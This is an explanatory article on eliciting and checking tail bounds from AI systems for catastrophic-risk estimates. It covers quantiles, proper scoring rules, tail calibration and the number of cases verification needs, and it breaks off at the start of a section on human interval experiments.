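# Eliciting Trustworthy Tail Bounds from AI Systems for Estimates of Catastrophic Outcomes

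## What a tail bound is and why catastrophe estimates depend on it

A tail bound is a value that an uncertain quantity exceeds only with a small stated probability, such as 1%. The tails are the thin ends of a probability distribution, where the unlikely outcomes lie. Engineers and insurers use tail bounds when the typical outcome is a poor guide. For example, a dam has to withstand a flood that comes once in centuries, and its builders learn little about that flood from an average spring. People who model the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) need tail bounds for the same reason, and some of them have begun to ask AI systems for them.

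Suppose an analyst has to report how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks could do in a large country over the coming year. Readers will use the report to set reserves and buy defences, so they need more than a best guess. The analyst asks a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for the amount that the year's damage has only a 1% chance of exceeding. The model returns $40 billion. The analyst asks a follow-up question, and the model returns a middle estimate of $1 billion and a range of $0.3 billion to $8 billion, labelled 90% likely to contain the true figure.

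Real risk models are meant to produce statements of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure from the research organisation SaferAI that should end in claims such as "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages".

Researchers put these questions to language models mostly because specialists are few and slow, and the questions are many. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that SaferAI needed thousands of estimates to apply its procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. Ransomware attacks on small businesses alone involved ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with an uncertainty range and a written reason, and go through two rounds. The team approached 43 cybersecurity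 experts, and nine accepted. For most of the work it used LLM-simulated experts, which are language models prompted to give estimates in the role of a specialist.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same complaint about scarcity from a workshop of 22 experts. Participants also worried about circularity, since the estimates come from the same sort of system whose dangers are being assessed. The paper does not treat this as a reason to rule out using AI estimates, but it makes checking whether they are trustworthy more pressing. That requires defining some terms.

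### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

The model's $40 billion is a claim about a quantile, the value below which a stated share of a probability distribution lies. For example, 99% of the distribution lies below the 0.99 quantile and 1% lies above it. If X is the year's damage, the analyst wants the 0.99 quantile, which is the number q for which P(X > q) = 0.01. The model's median of $1 billion is the 0.5 quantile.

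An interval is a lower and an upper value said to contain the truth with a stated probability, called its nominal level. The model's interval runs from $0.3 billion to $8 billion at a nominal level of 90%. By the usual convention, the remaining 10% splits evenly, with 5% below the interval and 5% above it. The upper end of a 90% interval is therefore only the 0.95 quantile, which the damage should exceed one year in twenty. An analyst who wanted the 1% bound as the upper end would have to ask for a 98% interval.

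A single year cannot settle whether the 90% label was right. If the damage comes to $12 billion, the model may have erred, or this may have been one of the one-in-ten cases that the label allows for. The analyst needs many questions with known answers. Suppose the model gives 90% intervals for 200 such quantities, and 150 of the intervals contain the true value. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the truth, is then 75%. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting by language models, write it as

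Coverage = (1/N) Σ 1(lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of interval i, yᵢ is the true value, and the 1(…) counts one for a hit and zero for a miss.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated model would have hit on about 180 of those 200 questions. For one-sided bounds, the analyst counts how many true values fall above their bounds. With 200 bounds at the 1% level, about two should. If 16 do, the model's "1%" has in practice meant 8%.

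An estimator can easily get good coverage with uninformative forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth. Sharpness therefore matters too. It is how narrow, and so how informative, a forecast is. The interval from $0.3 billion to $8 billion is sharper than one from zero to $500 billion, and a bound of $40 billion is sharper than one of $4,000 billion. An estimator can always make a forecast safer by making it less sharp, but the analyst then learns less from it.

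The opposite fault is overprecision, or excessive certainty about one's estimate. It shows when coverage falls below the nominal level, as in the example above, where 90% intervals had 75% coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko found overprecision in all 11 language models they tested, since none reached 90% coverage with its 90% intervals.

### Three requests that are easy to confuse

The analyst asked for an extreme quantile. This means the analyst sets the probability at 1% and the estimator supplies a dollar value.

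Someone else might fix the event and ask for its probability, such as the probability of an attack that cuts power to a third of the country for a week. The answer is one small number, say 0.1%. Where the event is "damage above $40 billion", both questions concern the same probability distribution, so an estimator who gave $40 billion as the 0.99 quantile should give 1% as the probability of exceeding it, but may not. Many catastrophes have no natural scale of size, so only the probability question makes sense for them. Aviation rules also specify an event and limit its probability. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft years.

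The remaining request is for an upper bound on a probability that is itself uncertain. Here the analyst wants a figure that the true annual probability of the blackout lies below, with 95% confidence. Two probabilities are now in play, one about the world and one about the estimator's knowledge of it, and they can lie far apart. Say an expert thinks it 90% likely that the annual probability is 1 in 1,000, and 10% likely that it is 1 in 10, because a certain weakness in the grid may or may not exist. Asked how likely the blackout is, the expert should average over both possibilities:

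0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1.1%.

The same expert should say 10% when asked for a 95% upper bound on the probability, and 0.1% when asked for the most plausible value. All of these answers honestly reflect the same beliefs, even though they span a factor of 100.

The same confusion can arise in AI risk models. Statisticians separate epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance about a fixed number, from aleatory uncertainty, or variation from one outcome to the next. The intervals in the SaferAI procedure cover only ignorance about averages. Its prompt instructs the language model that a 90% interval should express confidence in the estimate and exclude variation within a population. A high quantile from such a model is therefore a bound on the *expected* annual damage, and the damage in an actual year can be much higher. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates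 total risk where damages are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and they recommend modelling tail risk separately.

### How much can rest on the rarest outcome

Suppose the truth about the analyst's coming year, which neither the analyst nor the model knows, looks like this.

| Kind of year | Probability | Damage | Probability × damage |
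|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Bad | 18% | $5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Catastrophic | 2% | $1,000 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss | | | $21.7 billion |

The expected loss is the average damage with each outcome weighted by its probability. The catastrophic row contributes 92% of it.

The model's median of $1 billion is exactly right. Its 90% interval, up to $8 billion, would contain the damage in 98 years out of 100, so if anything it is too wide. But its 1% bound of $40 billion is too low by a factor of 25. Ordinary and bad years make up only 98% of the probability, so the 0.99 quantile falls in the catastrophic row, at $1,000 billion. A check of only medians and 90% intervals would have missed this error.

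The two kinds of error also differ in how much they change the expected loss. If the model had got the median wrong by a factor of two, and the analyst had put ordinary years at $2 billion, the estimated expected loss would have been $22.5 billion, less than 4% off. An analyst who takes the $40 billion as the damage in the worst 2% of years gets an expected loss of $2.5 billion, about a ninth of the true figure.

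The same table shows why a bound on the average can't replace a bound on the outcome. The analyst could be 99% sure that the expected loss is below $30 billion, and be right, even though the damage has a 2% chance of being more than thirty times that amount.

Even a correct bound can mislead if its level isn't extreme enough. If the probability of the catastrophic year falls to 0.9% and ordinary years become correspondingly more likely, the true 1% bound is only $5 billion, because the catastrophe now lies beyond the 99th percentile. Yet the expected loss is still about $10.7 billion. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, a $1,000 billion catastrophe adds $1 billion to the expected loss at a probability of 0.1%, and a catastrophe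 ten times larger adds the same amount at 0.01%. The analyst therefore has to ask for bounds further out in the tail when the possible harm is larger.

Actual cyber losses are lopsided too, though less neatly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in 2024 that most direct reported losses from cyberattacks are around $0.5 million, while the risk of losses of at least $2.5 billion has grown. A $2.5 billion loss equals 5,000 typical ones. Mexico Business News' *The IMF Warns of A Systemic Shock to the Financial Sector* quotes a figure from the IMF's work for the maximum loss to expect in most years, which had reached $141 million by 2021. If an analyst planned for that maximum, a $2.5 billion loss would be about 18 times the planned amount.

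Distributions built from expert judgment can have the same shape. When the nine experts in SaferAI's cyber study estimated the ransomware risk, Murray and colleagues found that at least three quarters of the simulated values were below the mean, which a minority of very high values pulled up.

Risk models also tend to underestimate risk because they cover only some scenarios. Jackson and colleagues note that many of these models may therefore give lower bounds on risk, while setting a safety threshold requires an upper bound. Missing scenarios and overly tight bounds both lower the total estimate, so there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

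### Overprecision and the other kinds of overconfidence

People would call the model's $40 billion overconfident, but psychologists have used that word for three different things. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes them with examples from a quiz. A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has *overestimated* her performance. If she thinks hers was the best score in the class, but half the class beat her, she has *overplaced* herself. *Overprecision* is being too certain, regardless of how good people think they are. A group of 100 students shows it if each is at least 90% sure of having scored below five, but 20 of them scored above five.

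Moore and Healy measured all of this at once. They had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy and some very hard. The students assigned probabilities to the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and were paid under a rule that rewarded honest probabilities. On hard quizzes they overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average, but rated themselves 1.36 points too low relative to others. On easy quizzes they underestimated their own scores and rated themselves too high relative to others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they pull both guesses toward what they had expected beforehand, and the guess about others more strongly.

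Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. Students gave about 90% probability to ranges that contained the actual score 73% of the time. Overprecision was worst before they had seen the quiz, when only 55% of the ranges contained the score. A forecaster of unprecedented cyber damage is arguably more like a student who hasn't seen the quiz than one who has just handed it in.

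A model's modesty is therefore no evidence that its bound is good. A language model may rate its own forecasting skill low, defer to human specialists, and still give 1% bounds that the true values exceed one time in ten. SaferAI's prompt includes the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident", but it doesn't specify which of these errors the model should correct, and only overprecision calls for a wider interval.

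The cause of overprecision is less clear. Moore and Healy concede that their theory explains little about when it should appear, and *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes it as the most durable and least understood form of overconfidence. In that article's experiments, the researchers inferred how precise people thought their estimates were from how far they shifted a single estimate in response to the consequences of guessing too high or too low. People shifted less than their actual knowledge warranted. An analyst makes the same error by adding too small a margin to a disaster estimate despite knowing that an underestimate would have serious consequences.

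Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, has since proposed that overprecision comes from neglecting all the ways one could be wrong. If that is right, this neglect should distort tail bounds badly, because a tail consists mostly of those ways. Someone who sets a bound of $40 billion may account for every familiar type of attack and still leave out a year in which one flaw disables the hospitals, the banks and the power grid together.

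## What scoring rules can reward and what data can verify in the tail

An analyst who suspects that the model's $40 billion figure leaves something out can reward estimators for good bounds, either by paying human experts or by training a model. The analyst can also compare past bounds with what later happened. In the tail, the rewards become weak incentives, and the comparisons need a great many cases.

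### Rewarding honest reports

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Most recent work treats the number as a penalty, so lower is better. Forecasters can easily game simple rules, by giving very wide intervals when a rule rewards only coverage or uselessly narrow ones when it rewards only sharpness.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting true beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty when the forecaster reports the distribution P and outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

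S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q under consideration, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Someone who believes Q then can't expect to gain by reporting anything else.

This guarantee covers only the best possible forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. All real forecasters are imperfect, so an analyst who cares about the tail has to choose a rule that is sensitive to it.

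### Scoring a single bound

The pinball loss is a proper score for one quantile. For a bound q at level τ and an outcome y, the loss is

τ (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is not.

For a 1% bound, τ is 0.99. The penalty is 0.99 for each dollar by which the damage exceeds the bound and 0.01 for each dollar by which the bound exceeds the damage.

To see why this rewards the right quantile, let F(q) be the probability that the damage is at or below q, and suppose the estimator raises q slightly. With probability 1 − F(q) the damage lies above the bound, and the loss falls at the rate τ. With probability F(q) it lies below, and the loss rises at the rate 1 − τ. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

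(1 − τ) F(q) − τ (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The expected loss decreases as q rises while F(q) is less than τ, and increases once F(q) is greater than τ. It is therefore lowest when q is the τ quantile, where F(q) = τ.

In the analyst's example, the coming year has an 80% chance of $1 billion in damage, an 18% chance of $5 billion and a 2% chance of $1,000 billion. The expected pinball loss is $19.4 billion for the model's bound of $40 billion and $9.8 billion for the correct bound of $1,000 billion. But in a year with $1 billion in damage, the loss is only $0.39 billion for the wrong bound and $9.99 billion for the correct one. The wrong bound gets the better score in 98 years out of 100, so an honest model scores better only over a record long enough to include a catastrophe.

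The same derivative tells a decision-maker which quantile to use. Suppose a hospital group sets aside money for cyberattacks. Each dollar it turns out to lack costs it an amount a, and each dollar it holds unnecessarily costs it an amount b. The expected cost is lowest where

F(q) = a / (a + b).

If an idle dollar costs 5 cents in lost returns and a missing dollar costs 95 cents in emergency borrowing and delayed care, the group should hold the 0.95 quantile. If a missing dollar costs $4.95, it should hold the 0.99 quantile. Anyone who plans around a 1% bound is therefore treating a one-dollar underestimate as 99 times as costly as a one-dollar overestimate. The formula assumes that every missing dollar costs the same. A shortfall large enough to close the hospitals costs more per dollar, so the group should hold more than the formula gives.

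### Scoring an interval

An interval at nominal level 1 − α has its ends l and u at the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles, so an analyst can score it by adding two pinball losses. If the outcome lies inside the interval, the sum is

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l).

If the outcome lies above u, the sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u), and a miss below l works the same way. Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972:

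(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u.

The first term of the interval score is the interval's width, and the rest is a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside the interval. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) builds the score from two pinball losses. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) differentiates the expected interval score directly and finds that it is lowest when the interval's endpoints are the two true quantiles.

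For a 99% interval α is 0.01, so each dollar of a miss costs 200. Compare a narrow 99% interval of $1 billion to $11 billion with a wide one of $1 billion to $61 billion:

| Damage in the year | Score of the narrow interval | Score of the wide interval |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 10 | 60 |
| $12 billion | 10 + 200 × 1 = 210 | 60 |
| $31 billion | 10 + 200 × 20 = 4,010 | 60 |

The narrow interval gains 50 points in each year when it contains the damage and loses 3,950 points in a year with $31 billion in damage. If those are the only two kinds of year, the narrow interval is the better forecast only if $31 billion years occur less than once in 80 years.

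The score separates into width and penalties for misses, so an analyst can also see why one forecaster beat another. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares two models that forecast the 2016/17 US flu season. Their 80% intervals were about equally wide, but one model incurred larger penalties for misses. Its intervals contained 88% of the outcomes and the other's contained all of them, so both sets of intervals were somewhat too wide.

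An analyst who wants to reward honest answers should ask for the 0.005 and 0.995 quantiles by name, because scoring rules cannot reward honest reports of every kind of 99% interval. Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some scoring rule makes its true value the only report with the best expected score. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that the interval with equal probability in each tail is elicitable. The shortest interval with 99% coverage is not elicitable, at least for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, and neither is "any interval that contains the truth with 99% probability".

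### Weak incentives for rare events

Many catastrophe questions ask for a probability instead of a dollar value. The Brier score penalises a reported probability r by (1 − r)² if the event happens and by r² if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Under the Brier score, a forecaster's expected penalty is the variance of the outcome, which doesn't depend on the report, plus the squared difference between the reported and true probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the forecaster reports 1 in 100,000. The error adds (0.001 − 0.00001)², or about 0.000001, to the expected penalty. At $1,000 per point, the forecaster would lose an average of a tenth of a cent by understating the risk a hundredfold. Someone who reports 60% for a fair coin would lose an average of $10, about ten thousand times as much.

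The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by −log of the probability it gave to what happened. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the extra expected penalty for the same report is

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.00001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99999) ≈ 0.0036 nats.

At $1,000 per point, that comes to $3.62. The incentive is more than three thousand times as strong as under the Brier score, though still small.

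Both rules also penalize overstating a risk by a given factor more than understating it by the same factor. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the forecaster reports 1 in 10, the extra expected Brier penalty is about 0.0098, 10,000 times the penalty for reporting 1 in 100,000. Under the logarithmic score, the ratio is about 28. Honest reporting still has the best expected score, but the Brier score gives a forecaster who can't tell whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 almost no incentive to find out.

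Luck easily hides differences of this size. In 1,000 independent questions, each with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that no event happens. If none does, the forecaster who said 1 in 100,000 scores better than the honest one under either rule.

The logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster who reports zero probability for something that then happens. The organisers of the US flu-forecasting contest avoided this by capping the penalty at 10, but Bracher and colleagues point out that the cap makes the rule improper. With natural logarithms, the penalty reaches 10 at a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a forecaster who believes a catastrophe is less likely than that does best under the cap by reporting zero.

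### Scoring the whole distribution

If the estimator supplies a full distribution, the analyst can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1(y ≤ x))² dx.

For each threshold x, F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x, and the term in brackets compares it with what happened. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score added up over all thresholds. It is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error.

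The CRPS averages over all quantile levels, so it gives the tail little weight. Suppose one forecaster knows the true distribution of the analyst's year, and another leaves out the catastrophe and gives an 80% chance of $1 billion and a 20% chance of $5 billion. The expected CRPS is $20.1 billion for the first and $20.5 billion for the second. Leaving out the outcome that makes up 92% of the expected loss worsens the score by only 2%, while the pinball loss at the 0.99 level doubles from $9.8 billion to $19.7 billion. An analyst who needs a 1% bound should score that bound directly.

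The CRPS and the logarithmic score can also rank forecasts differently when they miss badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its fatter tail gave 190 a higher probability. The second does better on a weighted sum of interval scores, which closely approximates the CRPS, because its quantiles were nearer to 190. The second was arguably more useful for planning hospital beds, since its 95% quantile was 128 beds, compared with 118 for the first.

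In the flu contest, two models had fairly good interval scores but exceptionally poor logarithmic scores because their tails were too light. Bracher and colleagues prefer distance-based scores for epidemics, but they concede that the logarithmic score may suit users for whom a single badly wrong forecast is very harmful. It may therefore suit people who assess catastrophes.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

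If people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. Analysts who care about extremes may still be tempted to score only the disasters, and the public does this routinely. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with the 2009 earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. A court later convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

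The demonstration used 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a signal and some noise. A "perfect" forecaster knew the signal and made the best possible use of it. An "extremist" also knew the signal, but added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to every forecast. Over all cases, the average absolute error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the perfect forecaster. The rankings under the CRPS and the logarithmic score reversed in the same way.

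Suppose the analyst multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. If the true density is g(y), the report with the best expected score is a density proportional to w(y)g(y), rather than g(y) itself. If the weight is 1 for disasters and 0 for everything else, the best report gives disaster a probability of 100%.

Selecting cases by their outcome makes forecast evaluations misleading, even when the forecasters are honest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. Calibrated forecasts look too low on such days, and nobody checks the days when demand was lower than forecast. Similarly, if an analyst tested language models on a database of past cyber disasters, the model that exaggerated most would score best.

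Analysts can avoid this by sorting cases by the forecast. For example, they can take every year for which a model gave at least a 5% chance of disaster and count how many disasters followed.

They can also put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1(y ≤ x))² dx.

With w(x) equal to 1 above some high threshold and 0 below it, the score depends only on the forecast's upper tail. It still uses every case, so a forecaster who predicts disaster in a quiet year is penalized, and the rule stays proper. When Lerch and colleagues applied it to the largest 5% of the scale, the extremist again came last by far, scoring 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. A third forecaster, who ignored the signal and always gave the long-run distribution, scored 0.019. The score heavily penalized gross exaggeration but hardly separated a well-informed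 forecaster from an uninformed one.

Weighting a score toward the tail doesn't add information either. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues measured how often tests based on different scores could distinguish a normal distribution from a fatter-tailed one with the same variance. They adjusted the sample so that about five cases fell in the tail region. At the most extreme thresholds, tests with the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference far more often than tests with weighted scores. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The most powerful test between two such distributions compares their log densities over all the data, so discarding the centre loses evidence.

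### What no score can identify

Scoring rules can't elicit some properties of the tail. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) study properties such as the largest possible outcome and the tail index, which describes how slowly the probability of extreme outcomes falls as they get larger. When two distributions are mixed, such a property takes the larger of their two values, however small the share of the more extreme distribution. If one distribution of damage stops at $10 billion and another at $1,000 billion, a mixture with one part in a million of the second also stops at $1,000 billion. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no such property is elicitable unless it is constant, so an analyst can't design a payment that makes an honest answer to "What is the worst possible damage?" the unique best reply.

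Asking for the full distribution doesn't solve the problem. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The set of distributions under consideration is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.
- The scoring rule is proper, and its expected value is finite for every pair of distributions in the set.
- The set contains at least one distribution with a heavier tail than the truth. Such a distribution either reaches higher values, or has the same upper limit and gives extreme outcomes a probability that becomes infinitely many times larger as they approach it.

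The set then contains forecasts with the wrong kind of tail whose expected scores are arbitrarily close to the true distribution's.

The proof mixes a small share λ of the heavier-tailed distribution F into the truth G. The mixture's expected penalty exceeds that of the truth by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × (S(G, F) − S(F, F)).

The bracket is a fixed number, so the whole expression goes to zero as λ does. Yet however small λ is, the heavier tail dominates far enough out, and the mixture's extremes are those of F. More worryingly, the same reasoning applies in reverse, when the *truth* contains a small share λ of a catastrophic distribution. A forecaster who leaves it out loses at most λ times the bracket in score, as in the CRPS example above, where leaving out the catastrophe worsened the score by 2%.

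The result is that the average score gap between a wrong forecast and the truth can be too small to notice, not that the wrong forecast can win on average. It also doesn't apply to a quantile at a fixed level, which the pinball loss scores correctly. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles are less extreme features and behave better. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, also behaves better, and an analyst can score it if the estimator reports the 0.99 quantile along with it. An analyst can therefore reward an honest 1% bound, but can't use the reward to confirm anything about what lies beyond that bound. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning for machine-learning forecasts and adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

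### Checking calibration in the tail

Using several scoring rules at once doesn't help, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove. They propose checking the tail for calibration directly. Their definition has two parts, for a high threshold t:

- **Occurrence.** The number of outcomes above t should match the number that the forecasts implied. If 1,000 forecasts each gave a 2% chance of damage above $10 billion, about 20 cases should exceed it. If 40 do, the occurrence ratio is 2 and the forecasts understated the danger by half.
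- **Severity.** The outcomes above t should be as far above it as the forecasts implied. For each one, the analyst computes Z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and the outcome. These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, disasters are worse than the forecasts allowed.

Formally, a forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated if, for every u between 0 and 1,

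P(Z ≤ u and Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → u

as t approaches the highest possible outcome. The numerator counts actual exceedances up to a given severity, and the denominator is the average forecast probability of an exceedance.

A forecaster can pass the usual calibration checks and fail this one. Allen and colleagues give an example, restated here in dollars. Suppose damage is equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 million and $200 million. Each time, a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between two forecasts, one spread evenly from zero to $200 million and the other from $100 million to $300 million. The 90% interval is $10 million to $190 million for the first forecast and $110 million to $290 million for the second, and each contains the damage exactly 90% of the time. Other central intervals also have perfect coverage.

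But the true probability of damage above $190 million is 10%, and the forecaster gives 5% or 55%, for an average of 30%. The true probability of damage above $199 million is 1%, and the average forecast is 25.5%. The forecaster's 1% bounds still look right on average, because the damage exceeds the low ones 2% of the time, twice the stated risk, and never exceeds the high ones.

The failure also occurs in real forecasts, where it can be more dangerous because the forecasts underestimate the chance of extremes. Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected the raw forecasts with both a thin-tailed logistic distribution and a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a fatter tail. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better and would have looked reliable on ordinary checks, but its tail was much too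 light for rainfall above 10 or 15 millimetres, roughly the wettest 1% and 0.5% of cases. The generalised extreme value version was well calibrated overall and much more reliable in the tail.

Training can improve tail calibration, but often with a trade-off. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model, from a simple statistical formula to neural networks, to forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme. None of the models was reliably calibrated for extreme winds after ordinary training with the CRPS, so they added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training objective.

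For the simple model, this reduced tail miscalibration by 65%, but made overall miscalibration 187% worse and the CRPS about 5% worse. Overall miscalibration had been small, so in absolute terms the tail improved by more than overall calibration worsened. Adding a threshold-weighted CRPS instead reduced tail miscalibration by 45% and made overall miscalibration only 14% worse. No single method worked best in every case. With one type of neural network, the direct penalty improved tail calibration by 2% on average, while the threshold-weighted score improved it by 49%.

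A model selected by its average score can still be badly calibrated in the tail. Wessel and colleagues trained the same neural network 100 times with the CRPS, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were well calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong there. The usual measures could not distinguish between them.

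They also wanted to study more extreme winds but didn't have enough data, even though every station records new outcomes every day. The threshold they used was much less extreme than a 1% bound.

### How many cases a check needs

Suppose an estimator has given n bounds at the 1% level, the cases are independent, and no outcome has exceeded its bound. If the true exceedance rate were 1% or more, the probability of such a clean record would be at most 0.99ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the analyst needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

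n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so 299 cases.

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table. The last column shows how many cases the analyst needs if one outcome exceeds its bound.

| Bound | Claimed exceedance rate | Cases needed with no exceedance | Cases needed with one exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 quantile | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 quantile | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

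As a rule of thumb, verifying a bound takes about 3/p cases with no exceedances, where p is the claimed exceedance rate. An analyst with one national damage figure per year would need about 300 years to verify a 1% bound. Expert panels are commonly tested on ten seed questions, and ten questions with no exceedances show only that the exceedance rate is below 26%. Conformal correction, which widens intervals by an amount learned from past misses, also needs many cases, since its standard form can't produce a finite 1% bound from fewer than 99.

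Even a perfectly calibrated estimator would usually fail this test. If outcomes exceed its bounds exactly 1% of the time, as stated, the chance of seeing no exceedances in 299 cases is only 5%. To pass reliably, an estimator needs a true exceedance rate below the stated 1%. At 0.1%, it would pass about 74% of the time.

Refuting a bad bound takes much less data. Suppose outcomes exceed an estimator's "1%" bounds 10% of the time. In 50 independent cases, the analyst has an 89% chance of seeing at least three exceedances. A calibrated estimator would produce that many only 1.4% of the time. Fifty questions can therefore expose gross overprecision. But if none of the 50 outcomes exceeds its bound, the analyst can conclude only that the exceedance rate is below about 6%, which doesn't confirm a 1% bound.

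### What correlated questions do to the numbers

These figures all assume that the cases are independent. Questions about catastrophes rarely are, because one flaw in widely used software can raise losses in every country and industry at once. Correlation doesn't change the average exceedance rate, but it makes the number of exceedances vary more from one test to the next, so each question provides less information.

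Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss. If n questions come in groups of m, and exceedances within a group have a correlation of ρ, the questions are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 299 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 81. A clean record would then show only that the exceedance rate is below 3.6%, and the analyst would need about 1,100 questions to support the original claim. If the correlation is complete, only the number of groups counts. Three hundred questions about 30 cyberattacks, where all ten bounds for an attack hold or fail together, amount to 30 cases. A clean record on them shows that the rate is below 9.5%.

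Even this correction fails if all the questions share a single cause. Suppose an estimator's bounds always hold in normal years, but in one year out of twenty a common software flaw pushes 40% of outcomes above their bounds. The long-run exceedance rate is 2%, twice what the estimator claims. The chance of seeing no exceedances in 299 questions would be about 0.2% if the questions were independent, but it is 95% if they all come from the same year. Adding more questions from that year would hardly help. The analyst would need questions from other years or questions that depend on different causes.

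Standard statistical tests only partly allow for such dependence. Lerch and colleagues describe corrections for forecasts that overlap in time, which include the correlations between neighbouring periods in the estimated uncertainty. Bracher and colleagues report that the most common test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that cover many places at once. Allen and colleagues assumed independent cases when they tested their rainfall forecasts, although one storm can soak many stations on the same day. Their 81,548 forecasts therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

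## Experiments with people on how to ask for an interval

An analyst can detect gross overprecision with only about fifty questions. Psychologists have been finding it in human volunteers since the 1960s, and they have also tested different ways of asking for an interval. In one experiment, some people named both ends of their 90% intervals themselves, and 29% of those intervals contained the true value. Other people gave a probability for each part of the scale, and 74% of the 90% intervals derived from their answers contained it. Researchers have since tried several of these formats on language models.

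### How large the error is

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the best-known early experiments, mostly with Harvard business students who knew the basics of decision analysis. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, they call their method direct fractile assessment ("fractile" is another word for quantile).

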